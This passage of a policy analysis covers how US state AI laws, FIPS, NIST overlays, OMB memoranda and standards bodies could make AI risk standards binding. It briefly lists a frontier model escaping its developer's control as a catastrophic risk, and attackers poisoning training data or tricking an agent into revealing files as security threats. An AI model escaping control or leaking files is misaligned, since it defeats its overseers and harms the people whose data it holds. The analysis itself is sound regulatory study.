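- testing, including attempts to make the system misbehave;
- following guidelines from state agencies;
- "an internal review process", if the company "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk management framework.

Lawyers disagree about the last item. Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature* presents compliance with the NIST profile as a defence in its own right. The statute's wording supports a narrower reading, under which the company must also have discovered the violation through its internal review. The difference matters in some cases but not others:

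| How the violation comes to light | Company follows the NIST profile | Company follows no framework |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own testing | Defence applies | Defence applies |
| Company's internal review | Defence applies | No defence under this item |
| Attorney general's investigation | Defence applies only on the broader reading | No defence |

On the narrower reading, the reference to NIST adds little. A company that tests its systems can already use the testing defence, and a company can avoid a lawsuit by correcting a violation within 60 days of a notice from the attorney general and confirming this in writing. On the broader reading, the clause is a powerful safe harbour, because it protects a company from penalties of $80,000 to $200,000 for a violation it cannot correct.

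Either way, a court would have to decide what it means to comply "substantially" with a document made up of suggestions. A certificate to ISO/IEC 42001 might be easier to present as evidence, since an outside auditor issues it. The NIST profile is also a poor match for much of what the act covers, because the profile deals with generative AI and the act applies to every kind of AI system, including one that only scores loan applications.

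The defence does not depend on how a system performs. But the act's ban on discrimination already requires intent, which unequal results alone do not prove. An employer would not breach the act merely by using the hiring system that selected women at 75% of the rate for men, whether or not the employer followed a standard.

### California, New York and Illinois: a duty to explain

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes California's SB 53, New York's amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 as variations on one template. Their main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The laws concern catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping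 its developer's control.

Each such company must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it manages these risks. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". This quotation is from *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the act in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The other two states' laws use almost the same wording.

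None of the three laws names a standard or requires a company to adopt one. The California Governor's Office (2025) summarised the state's duty as describing how a company "has incorporated" standards, which is slightly stronger than the statute. If one developer wrote that it holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and another that it had studied the available standards and found none suitable for catastrophic risks, both would probably comply, because both would have described their approach. New York requires somewhat more, because a company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the matter, but the second developer could still comply by giving its reasons.

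The duty to explain is binding, but the standards themselves remain voluntary unless a company commits to following them. All three laws require a company to "implement" and "comply with" the framework it publishes, so a developer that promises in its framework to follow ISO/IEC 42001 could violate state law by breaking that promise. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a company that fails to follow its own framework can face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. This gives a cautious company a reason to promise less, since a vague commitment is harder to break.

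#### Federal rules as a substitute

The three laws also let a company satisfy state requirements by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that a state agency has designated as having suitable requirements. Once a company declares that it intends to follow the document, it counts as complying with the state's rules to the extent that it does so, and failing to follow the document violates state law.

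This is the closest these laws come to incorporation by reference. Federal guidance that is voluntary under federal law could become binding under California law on a company that chose to follow it. But only federal documents qualify, so a state could not designate ISO/IEC 42001 directly. The document must also set requirements for reporting serious incidents that are at least roughly as strict as the state's own, but the NIST framework sets no reporting deadlines.

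| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish a framework begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What a federal document can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole act |
| How the state designates it | By regulation, if it chooses | By regulation, if it chooses | By a notice on the agency's website |
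| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

Illinois offers the largest concession and attaches the most conditions. A federal document must also require independent audits at least roughly equivalent to the state's, and there is no obvious federal document that does. A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead treat developers as having met certain duties if they agreed to be bound by safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice.

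#### Keeping the laws current

California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's key definitions every year, taking account of "widely accepted national and international standards", but it can only advise the legislature. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises this arrangement as too slow for a national law. The group wants federal agencies to be able to start formal standard-setting and require companies to meet the resulting standards, which could include minimum safety measures.

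New York is closer to that model. Its Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the RAISE Act, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes the department's long experience with cybersecurity regulation. The department could probably specify how fully a company must explain its use of standards. Its authority to order a company to follow a standard is less clear, because the statute refers to reporting and publication, not minimum safety measures.

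The same law firm warns that federal action could affect the California and New York laws. An executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". "Standard" here means a uniform national policy rather than a technical document, and the order does not make any existing AI standard binding.

#### What Illinois's auditors must follow

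The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor each year, starting in 2028. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".

That phrase has a settled meaning in financial auditing, where professional bodies publish the standards and accountants know which ones apply. Audits of frontier AI safety have no comparable standards. An auditor could borrow from ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers of AI management systems, but those certifiers check a company against ISO/IEC 42001. In Illinois, the auditor must assess the company's internal controls and decide whether it has substantially complied with the statute, which includes following its own framework. Two competent auditors could choose different methods, but the act requires them to describe their methodology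 in the report.

The act is more precise about the auditor's independence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and must be given access to unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) puts the maximum penalty for failing to have an audit at $1 million for a first violation.

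Unlike FIPS 140-3, the arrangement has no government programme to accredit auditors, and no official has to approve their findings before a model goes on sale. The developer publishes the report within 30 days but can remove trade secrets and security details first. It can make the same redactions if the attorney general asks for the report. Until a standards body writes rules for this kind of audit, much will depend on which auditors developers choose.

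### FIPS 199, FIPS 200 and AI overlays

Federal agencies already have to apply one set of standards to their AI systems, because an AI system that an agency runs is also an information system. FIPS 199, issued in 2004, makes the agency rate the harm that could follow if the system failed in each of three respects:

security category = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}.

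Each impact is low if the harm to the agency or to individuals would be limited, moderate if it would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic. For example, an agency that uses an AI system to help process disability claims might rate confidentiality as moderate. It might rate integrity as high, because altered data could deprive people of essential income, and availability as low, because staff could work without the system for a few days.

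FIPS 200 then takes the highest of the three ratings, so the whole system counts as high-impact. The standard also sets minimum requirements in 17 areas, such as access control and incident response. Agencies must meet them with controls from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security measures with a starting set, or baseline, for each impact level. The agency may adjust the baseline to its circumstances if it documents its reasons.

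As with FIPS 140-3, NIST can revise the detail without the Secretary's approval, which gives AI controls a way into binding federal requirements. In August 2025 NIST proposed a series of "control overlays" for AI systems. An overlay is a ready-made adjustment of the baseline for a particular technology or setting. The proposal covered five cases:

1. using generative AI, such as an assistant based on a language model;
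2. using and fine-tuning AI that makes predictions;
3. using a single AI agent, which can take actions on its own;
4. using several agents together;
5. developing AI systems.

An overlay does not become mandatory when NIST publishes it, but the government could require AI controls without a new FIPS. OMB could order agencies to use the overlay, or an agency head could do so for one department. NIST could also move the most important AI controls into the baselines of SP 800-53, and FIPS 200 would then make them part of every agency's starting point.

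The weakness of this route is that it addresses only security. An overlay can help stop an attacker from corrupting a claims system's training data or tricking an agent into revealing files, but it does not limit how often the system may wrongly reject claims when everything works as designed. FIPS 199 counts harm to individuals only if it results from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

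### Could NIST issue an AI FIPS?

NIST could almost certainly issue a FIPS for AI security. For example, a FIPS that required agencies to test AI agents against known attacks would fit easily within NIST's existing authority over federal information systems, and could meet its own requirement of a compelling cybersecurity need.

A FIPS on AI risk in general would be harder to justify. NIST could rely on the Secretary's power to bind agencies for the sake of efficiency, and argue that a system that makes many errors is inefficient. That argument is weaker for harms that don't make the agency less efficient, such as unfair treatment of one group of claimants by a fast and cheap system. Congress also told NIST to write its AI risk framework as a voluntary document, which suggests that Congress did not expect a separate binding standard, though it does not forbid one.

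If NIST issued such a standard, FIPS 199 and 200 would be a better model than a FIPS that simply adopted ISO/IEC 42001. One part could sort AI systems into levels by how badly they might harm people. Another could require practices for each level and refer to a NIST publication for the details. The government would set the thresholds, as in the sketch rule for hiring, and could still cite ISO/IEC 42001 for the rest.

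The main argument for a FIPS over a White House memorandum is that it is more durable. A FIPS goes through public comment and an approval process, and agencies cannot waive it, whereas OMB replaced its 2024 AI memoranda within about a year, after the presidency changed hands. But durability is a drawback if the content is wrong, and the methods for measuring many AI risks are still too weak to write into a standard that agencies cannot waive. A narrow FIPS on AI security is therefore easier to defend for now than a broad one on AI risk.

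### The proposed federal act

Some members of Congress wanted to make the NIST framework binding on agencies by statute. Senators Jerry Moran and Mark Warner introduced the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act in November 2023, and a group of representatives introduced a House version in January 2024. NIST would have written guidelines for applying its framework in government, and OMB would have required agencies to use them. The bill also provided for contract language that would have applied the requirements to suppliers.

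Neither chamber passed the bill, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. It would have settled the question of authority for a broad AI FIPS, but not the problem of content, because the framework sets no pass mark and lets each user decide how much risk to tolerate. Six months after the bill lapsed, the White House told NIST to revise the framework. Had the bill passed, agencies would soon have had to follow a document that the administration wanted to change.

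### OMB's conditions for using and buying AI

OMB has since imposed conditions by memorandum. Memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, covers agencies' own use of AI. It applies its strictest rules to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. For these systems, agencies must:

- test the system before using it;
- complete an impact assessment;
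- monitor its performance and any harm;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide human oversight;
- offer people affected by its decisions a remedy or appeal;
- seek feedback from users and the public.

An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The requirements overlap heavily with ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework, but OMB wrote them into the memorandum instead of requiring agencies to conform to either document.

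A companion memorandum, M-25-22, directs agencies to write purchasing contracts that let them carry out these practices, protect government data and avoid dependence on one supplier. In December 2025 OMB added M-26-04, which requires suppliers of large language models to agree to two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Agencies must also ask these suppliers for documents such as a summary of the model and an acceptable use policy.

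These are real purchasing conditions, but the government wrote them itself. No standards body has defined ideological neutrality, and an agency cannot test for it the way a laboratory tests an implementation of AES. The memoranda also do not make an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate a general condition of sale, although an agency could ask for one in a particular contract.

### Government drafts for private standards bodies

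NIST is trying to improve the supply of private standards. In March 2025 it announced a pilot project to write "zero drafts" of AI standards. NIST collects comments from people who might never join a standards committee, then writes a draft and submits it to a standards body, which can change it as it likes. The first subjects included documentation of AI models and data, and methods of testing AI systems.

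A zero draft reverses the usual order of a FIPS, in which the government adapts a finished private standard. It is closer to the history of ISO/IEC 19790, which began as an American federal text. If a standards body puts a zero draft through its own consensus process, the result can qualify as a voluntary consensus standard, and the 1995 Act's preference for such standards would then apply. NIST would have influenced the standard without requiring anyone to follow it. A zero draft on testing could be especially useful because ISO/IEC 42001 lacks detailed test steps.

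NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the AI Safety Institute until June 2025) is working on the same gap. In January 2026 it published draft practices for running automated benchmark tests of language models. In February it began an initiative on standards for AI agents' security, identity and ability to work with other systems. All of this is guidance that the center has no power to require companies to use, but a regulator could cite the finished documents, as the FDA and the NRC cite outside standards.

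No federal regulation appears to incorporate ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 23894 or the NIST framework by reference. Makers of AI-based medical devices must follow the FDA's version of ISO 13485, but that is a quality standard for all devices, not an AI risk management standard.

### The June 2026 executive order

A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of one of its own models at the government's request.

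The framework adds early access to models, which FIPS and ISO/IEC 42001 do not provide. Testers could use that access to look for dangerous abilities before a model's public release. The framework does not make any AI risk management standard binding. A company preparing an encryption module for FIPS 140-3 can look up every requirement and test step in advance. ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework contain no comparable list for frontier developers, so a developer that followed them would still not know beforehand which test results might lead the government to object.

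## What happens when the standard or the technology changes

Texas protects some companies that comply with "the most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile, so NIST could change what Texas law protects by publishing a new version. Federal agencies normally cannot write rules that automatically adopt future versions of a standard, because under the Code of Federal Regulations an incorporation by reference covers only the edition that the Director of the Federal Register approved.

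### Why federal rules cite one edition

In 1979 the Office of the Federal Register noted that some agencies were enforcing later editions of standards than the ones their regulations cited. A company that bought the cited edition could therefore have followed the wrong text. The office thought the most effective remedy was to withdraw all existing approvals and make agencies apply again.

Bremer's *Incorporation by Reference in an Open-Government Age* (2013), which draws on interviews with federal agencies, defends fixed references. They give clear notice of the law and let the agency decide whether to adopt a new edition, which may be weaker than the last. In 2011, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) objected to automatic updates on legal grounds, because they would hand the government's authority to standards bodies and deprive the public of its chance to comment.

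OSHA has also said that incorporated standards quickly go out of date, and that employers then struggle to find copies of the old editions they must follow. Bremer reports that agencies reduce this problem when they apply their rules. The Coast Guard can approve equipment built to a newer edition if the manufacturer shows that it works at least as well. When an employer has followed a newer edition, OSHA may record a "de minimis" violation, meaning one with no direct effect on safety, though the employer still has a violation on its record.

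An AI regulator could copy the Coast Guard and let companies follow a later edition of ISO/IEC 42001 if they showed that it was equally protective. This would be harder to show than it is for a life jacket, because a management system standard has no measured performance to compare.

### How much power a private body may have

OSHA's point about handing over authority reflects the private nondelegation doctrine, a constitutional rule that bars the federal government from giving private parties governmental power without supervision. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the doctrine's limits to two cases about coal.

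In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and the miners in a district negotiate wages and hours that bound everyone else. The Court objected that the law let companies regulate their competitors. Congress then changed the scheme so that boards of producers could only propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or modify. The Court upheld that version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940).

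The Court relied on the same distinction in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in 2025. Telecommunications companies must pay into a fund that subsidises services for groups such as people on low incomes. A private non-profit company estimates the fund's costs and the industry's revenue, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses these figures to set the rate each company pays. The challengers argued that the FCC rubber-stamped the company's work.

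The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three. The Harvard Law Review's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) lists the controls that persuaded the majority: the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget, hears complaints against the company afresh and alone sets the rate. The majority thought it was enough that the company's recommendations needed the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

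This test favours ordinary incorporation by reference. An agency that adopts a dated edition of ISO/IEC 42001 has approved that text, even if it makes no changes. A federal rule that referred to whatever edition is current would be much easier to challenge, because the next edition would bind companies without any decision by the agency. The CPSC's automatic updates fall between the two, since the agency can reject a revision, but the revision takes effect if the agency does nothing. A court might treat that inaction as approval, but the question did not arise in *Consumers' Research*.

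At least one federal open reference has survived a challenge. The Longshore Act, which compensates injured dock workers, requires use of the "most recent" edition of a medical guide published by the American Medical Association, a private body. According to WorkCompWriter (2021), a blog on workers' compensation law, the Labor Department's Benefits Review Board upheld the requirement in December 2020. That decision came before *Consumers' Research*, and an administrative board's decisions carry less authority than a federal court's.

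The doctrine remains unsettled. Justice Jackson questioned whether it is viable, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether a private horse-racing authority may investigate, fine and sue people. The Fifth Circuit ruled against these powers because the Federal Trade Commission can step in only at a late stage, while the Sixth Circuit upheld them. Both sides' requests for Supreme Court review were pending in September 2026. The outcome would matter most for a federal AI law that let private auditors punish companies.

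### State laws that cite the latest version

*Consumers' Research* does not decide whether a state may cite the latest version of a standard, because it concerns federal power and state courts apply their own constitutions. A company could still make the due process argument from *Carter Coal* if a state let its competitors write the rules, but that argument is weaker against a broad standards committee than against a group of coal producers.

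The AMA guide is the best evidence of how state courts might rule, because many states require doctors to use it when they rate permanent injuries. These courts have disagreed about laws with very similar wording.

In 1996 New Mexico's Supreme Court upheld a reference to the "most recent edition" of a private standard. According to WorkCompWriter's *The AMA Is on Another Collision Course with Protz* (2020), the court accepted that a state may adopt private standards even if the private body revises them periodically. In 2011 the Supreme Court of Arizona interpreted the same phrase in a state agency's rule and concluded that the rule followed each new edition, since an agency that wanted only the fifth edition would probably have named it.

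Pennsylvania's Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Protz* (2017). It objected to "incorporating, sight unseen, subsequent modifications" (quoted in Langham, *Pennsylvania High Court Magnifies Protz*, 2017) without criteria to guide and restrain the private body. A lower court had tried to fix the problem by sending the case back for a rating under the fourth edition of the AMA Guides, according to WorkCompWriter's *Pennsylvania High Court Strikes Down Use of Most Recent AMA Guides* (2017), but the Supreme Court struck down the provision.

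A year later, Oklahoma's Supreme Court took a third approach, holding that "current edition" meant the edition in force when the legislature passed the law, as Midpage's *Hill v. American Medical Response* explains. That reading avoided the constitutional problem by tying the law to a single edition.

Colorado's original AI law could have led to the same dispute, because it cited the latest versions of both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. A court that followed *Protz* might have rejected future versions of both, although the law also let companies use an equivalent framework. The legislature replaced the law before any court had to decide the question.

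Texas has a stronger position because NIST is a public agency, so the objection to private lawmaking does not apply, and because the profile supports a defence instead of imposing a duty. The choice of edition still matters. If Texas courts followed Arizona's approach, a company that kept using the 2024 profile could lose its defence when NIST replaced that profile. Under Oklahoma's approach, the 2024 profile would still support the defence, however outdated it became. A legislature could avoid the uncertainty by naming an edition and letting a state agency adopt later ones.

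### Outdated references in FIPS

The history of FIPS shows what happens when nobody maintains fixed references. NIST explains that many withdrawn FIPS had adopted industry standards but had not kept up with later revisions. Most withdrawals after 1995 came in six batches:

| Date | FIPS withdrawn | Titles that cite a numbered outside standard |
|---|---|---|
| May 1996 | 18 | 17 |
| July 1997 | 33 | 17 |
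| November 1998 | 16 | 11 |
| February 2000 | 33 | 15 |
| February 2005 | 18 | 2 |
| September 2008 | 10 | 1 |

The table leaves out a few smaller withdrawals, such as those of the Data Encryption Standard and two related documents in May 2005.

Sixty of the 100 titles in the first four batches of withdrawals cite a numbered outside standard, compared with three of the 28 in the last two. Outdated industry standards therefore explain the withdrawals of the 1990s and 2000 much better than the later ones, which mostly removed the government's own codes and guidelines.

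The government issued FIPS 107, the Ethernet standard, in October 1984 and never revised it. By the time NIST withdrew it in May 1996, IEEE had approved a version of Ethernet ten times as fast. NIST did better with the standard for writing calendar dates, which moved from ANSI's 1968 edition to the 1985 edition and then the 1997 one. But each update needed a separate decision, and NIST had well over a hundred standards to maintain.

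The withdrawals probably did little harm. NIST noted that products built to some of the standards were widely available, and that the 1995 Act already directed agencies to use industry standards. Manufacturers also had commercial reasons to make computers that could exchange data. Manufacturers have less reason to limit the risks their products create for other people, so withdrawing an outdated AI risk standard could leave risks that companies would not address on their own.

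### Eleven years to replace FIPS 140-2

Even a standard that NIST actively maintains can take a long time to change. The move from FIPS 140-2 to FIPS 140-3 followed this timetable, according to the Federal Register and NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 August 2015 | NIST asks the public about using the ISO/IEC texts |
| 22 March 2019 | Secretary of Commerce approves FIPS 140-3 |
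| 22 September 2019 | FIPS 140-3 takes effect |
| 20 March 2020 | NIST publishes the SP 800-140 series |
| 22 September 2020 | Validation programme accepts the first FIPS 140-3 submissions |
| 1 April 2022 | Programme stops accepting FIPS 140-2 submissions for new certificates |
| 22 September 2026 | All remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates move to a historical list |

Agencies can keep using modules on the historical list and can still buy them for existing systems. The long overlap spared agencies from replacing working equipment all at once. NIST had also warned that buyers might find few FIPS 140-3 modules for several years.

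FIPS 140-3 uses the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2025) replaced that edition in February 2025, before the old certificates expired. The new edition adds some requirements, removes others and rearranges the rest. It also has a seventh annex, on secure development, manufacturing and operation. ISO and IEC revised the companion test standard, ISO/IEC 24759, in the same year.

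NIST does not appear to have adopted the new editions. Its transition page, last updated in March 2025, still lists the 2012 and 2017 texts. atsec's *Highlights from ICMC 2025* (2025) describes a conference talk on parts of the new ISO/IEC 19790 that will need guidance from the validation programme, but gives no date for adopting the new edition.

FIPS 140-3 is unclear about which edition of the ISO/IEC text applies. NIST wrote in the notice announcing the standard that it intended to cite a specific version that it considered acceptable. Yet section 3.1 of FIPS 140-3 names the 2012 and 2017 editions and provides that "the latest edition of the referenced document (including any amendments) applies". Read literally, that sentence made the 2025 editions binding as soon as ISO and IEC published them.

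NIST may have meant only the 2012 text with its later corrections, since another passage bases FIPS 140-3 on that edition and a 2015 corrigendum. This narrower reading fits NIST's stated intention and its practice. It is also more workable, because NIST wrote its changes for the clauses of the older editions, and some might not fit the rearranged text. The drafting is still poor. A similar sentence in a rule for private companies would leave them unsure which requirements they had to meet, and could face the constitutional objection to open references.

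### Comparison with the pace of AI

NIST took 43 months to go from consultation to approval of FIPS 140-3. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses time horizons as one measure of progress. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. *METR Time Horizons Now 10x/Year*, an analysis of earlier METR data, had already found the same rate of growth, about tenfold a year.

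At that rate, the number of doublings in 43 months would be

43 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 12,

and 2^12 is about 4,000. The same calculation gives the following results for other intervals:

| Interval | Months | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140-3, consultation to approval | 43 | 12 |
| FIPS 140-3, consultation to first submissions | 61 | 17 |
| Longest normal gap between ISO reviews | 60 | 17 |
| Changes to NIST's online list of approved algorithms, August 2024 to September 2025 | 13 | 4 |
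| Changes to the same list, September 2025 to June 2026 | 9 | 2 to 3 |

These figures are not forecasts. METR reported that public models could now complete tasks of up to 27 hours, and multiplying that by 4,000 gives more than 50 years of full-time work. Nobody knows whether the trend can continue that far, or whether the measure would still be meaningful if it did. At the slower rate before 2024, about threefold a year, task length would grow about 50-fold in 43 months, which is still a very large change during a single revision.

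The measure also covers a limited range of work. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* cautions that progress may not have sped up as much where answers are hard to check. Time horizons also do not directly measure risk. For example, a hiring system does not become more discriminatory just because leading models can complete longer programming tasks.

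Changes in technology are less of a problem for a process standard than the comparison with the Federal Information Processing Standards suggests. A duty to name a responsible manager, keep records or assess a system before release makes sense however capable the system is. ISO/IEC 42001 contains few technical details that could become obsolete, which helps it last, but its vagueness also makes it hard to enforce.

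The timing of ISO/IEC 42001's reviews is a bigger concern. The standard lets a company reassess risks at "planned intervals", and if a company did so once a year, time horizons could grow tenfold between assessments. The company must also reassess when someone proposes a significant change, but that may not help if the system stays the same while customers find new uses for it or criminals get better tools for attacking it.

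Tests become outdated fastest. According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. METR added longer tasks in early 2026 and was using new, harder ones by November. A regulation that cited the original set would now require a test that reveals little about the differences between the best models, because they largely pass it. Yet a regulator that let METR change a binding test at will would give a private organisation the kind of power at issue in *Protz*.

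### A stable text with annexes that change faster

FIPS 140-3 suggests a way to handle this difference, because NIST can replace the annexes while the main text stays the same. For AI, the stable part could be clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001. A regulator's annex could list the systems covered, the tests they must undergo and the limits they must meet.

This division has saved time in cryptography. NIST issued its quantum-resistant signature standards as separate FIPS and could then add them to its list of approved algorithms without replacing FIPS 140-3. But an agency with the power to revise an annex may not use it. Four of the seven documents in the SP 800-140 series still date from March 2020. They may have needed no changes, but an AI regulator could not safely assume the same about its tests. It should have to re-examine its annex at least every six months and explain any decision to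 leave a test in place.

A regulator of private companies would also face the presumption against incorporating an agency's own publications by reference, although exceptions are possible, as with the NRC's regulatory guides. The Office of the Federal Register fears that without this presumption the Code could become "a mere index to material published elsewhere".

Bremer advises against putting the annex in guidance, even though the regulator could then change it at will. Guidance does not bind companies, so the regulator may be unable to punish those that ignore it. If the regulator treats the guidance as binding anyway, it has made a rule without public comment.

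A safer option is to print the annex in the regulation and amend it through direct final rules. At the Federal Aviation Administration, such a rule generally has a 60-day comment period, and the agency confirms it within 15 days if nobody objects. The whole process takes less time than AI time horizons take to double. But a single adverse comment can halt it, and changes to AI safety tests would almost certainly attract one from a developer or an advocacy group.

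Congress could provide a procedure better suited to contested changes. Under a statute on swimming pool drain covers, the CPSC can adopt a revised private standard after deciding that the revision is in the public interest and giving the public 30 days' notice. This is nearly as fast as an automatic update, but the agency must approve the new text, which makes the procedure easier to reconcile with *Consumers' Research*.

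Bremer proposes a slower version with more safeguards. An interested party would petition the agency, identify what had changed in the standard and explain why the rule should change to match. The agency could then issue a direct final rule and, if someone objected, still go ahead after publishing a response to the objection. Petitions would save the agency from tracking every revision. For AI, the regulator would also need to be able to start the process, since developers would have little reason to ask for stricter tests.

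Updating the annexes faster would not fix a fault in the main text. NIST can update its list of algorithms, but that does not bring the 2025 edition's rewritten requirements into FIPS 140-3. An AI regulator would therefore also need the power to replace individual clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 in its own rule, as the CPSC did with ASTM's section on mattress size, without waiting for a new edition.

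## Who writes the standards and who can read them

Even if an AI regulator can replace clauses of a private standard, it starts from a text written by other people, many of whom work for companies that would have to follow the rule. Anyone outside the committee normally has to pay to read the standard. Authorship and access matter more for a standard on discrimination or safety than for one on the holes in paper tape.

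### Who sits on the AI committees

SC 42, the committee that wrote ISO/IEC 42001, is part of JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology. JTC 1 (2025) reports 47 national bodies and more than 4,500 experts across its work as a whole, but those totals do not show who employs the experts.

More is known about JTC 21, the European committee writing standards for the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), a study by a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying, identified 143 members:

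| Background | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The group found most of these people by searching LinkedIn for mentions of JTC 21, because CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of members. Nearly a quarter of the corporate members worked for US companies, including four at Microsoft and four at IBM. The sample is incomplete, since the Commission puts the membership at more than 200. It may also contain too many consultants, who have a commercial reason to advertise their committee work.

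The committee's own figures, however, suggest that industry experts are now a minority. CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* (2024) describes a task group that JTC 21 created to help more kinds of people take part. The group sent members a questionnaire in March 2025, and according to the European Commission, the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. Two months before the questionnaire, officials had acknowledged in the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry was still the majority.

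Both counts could be correct if they treat consultants differently. Corporate Europe Observatory groups consultants with corporations, which gives a business majority of 55%. If the questionnaire let consultants describe themselves as independents, the same 143 people would produce a non-industry majority of 62%. Outsiders cannot check this, because the results are on a platform that only committee members and a few officials can access.

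#### Numbers and influence

A head count also does not show how companies gain influence. National standards bodies hold the votes in JTC 21, and each forms its position in a national committee. A company with offices in several countries can join several of these committees, while a small firm usually joins one. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about seeing people from seven countries support the same view, then learning that they all had the same line manager.

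The national committees that publish their membership also have business majorities. Industry holds more than half the seats in France and the United Kingdom, and 30 of 52 in the Netherlands. Civil society has 4% of the French seats and 2 of the 89 British seats. An officer of one national committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work closely and at most five write the text.

Civil society groups have some influence in JTC 21. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group responsible for EN 18286, the quality management standard for the AI Act. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reported that the working group agreed unanimously on the draft in October 2025. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) lists consumer, union, equality and children's rights groups among the roughly 200 participants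 at a meeting in Copenhagen the following month.

EU law guarantees access to standard-setting for four organisations, which represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests, but they cannot vote. The Commission gives them grants averaging about €4.2 million a year in total, which have to cover their work on standards for every subject.

The international committee appears to be less diverse. Experts who had worked on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies dominate SC 42. The Observatory also found that a Huawei executive chaired SC 42 and that a Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001. The same employee edited the corresponding project in JTC 21. The union newsletter's contributors could not attend SC 42's meeting in Sydney in October 2025 and had to rely on its documents.

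One anonymous expert on both committees said that industry lobbying often kept ISO and IEC's AI documents to recommendations, because requirements cost companies money. This is one person's account, but it fits ISO/IEC 23894, which contains only guidance. The same expert said US technology companies pushed hard to use ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act. The dispute delayed European work on quality management by more than a year, and JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead.

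A US regulator that adopted ISO/IEC 42001 would therefore take its text from SC 42, the committee where outside groups have the least say. It could partly make up for this by asking for public comments on each clause it planned to adopt, and by approaching unions, patients or job applicants who had no seat on the committee.

### The European Ombudsman's inquiry

On 16 July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman. It argued that harmonised standards count as EU law once the Commission has cited them, so the Commission should make sure the drafting is open. It wanted rules like those for the expert groups that advise the Commission on new laws.

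JTC 21 works under strict confidentiality. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should stay within the bodies cooperating in the work. Under their code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes should not reveal who else took part or who those people work for. In January 2025, the Commission told the campaign group that anyone interested could register with a national standards body and ask to join. It also said that it was "not responsible for the content they produce".

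The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, published as *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked the Commission 13 questions. She found its denial of responsibility hard to reconcile with recent rulings. She also pointed out that CEN and CENELEC would have to make both technical choices and broad choices about how far to protect people's safety and rights.

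The Commission replied on 12 February 2026 and attached a statement from CEN and CENELEC. The complaint and the answers compare as follows:

| Corporate Europe Observatory's request | Answer |
|---|---|
| Publish the experts' affiliations | The Commission holds no such record, and the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert |
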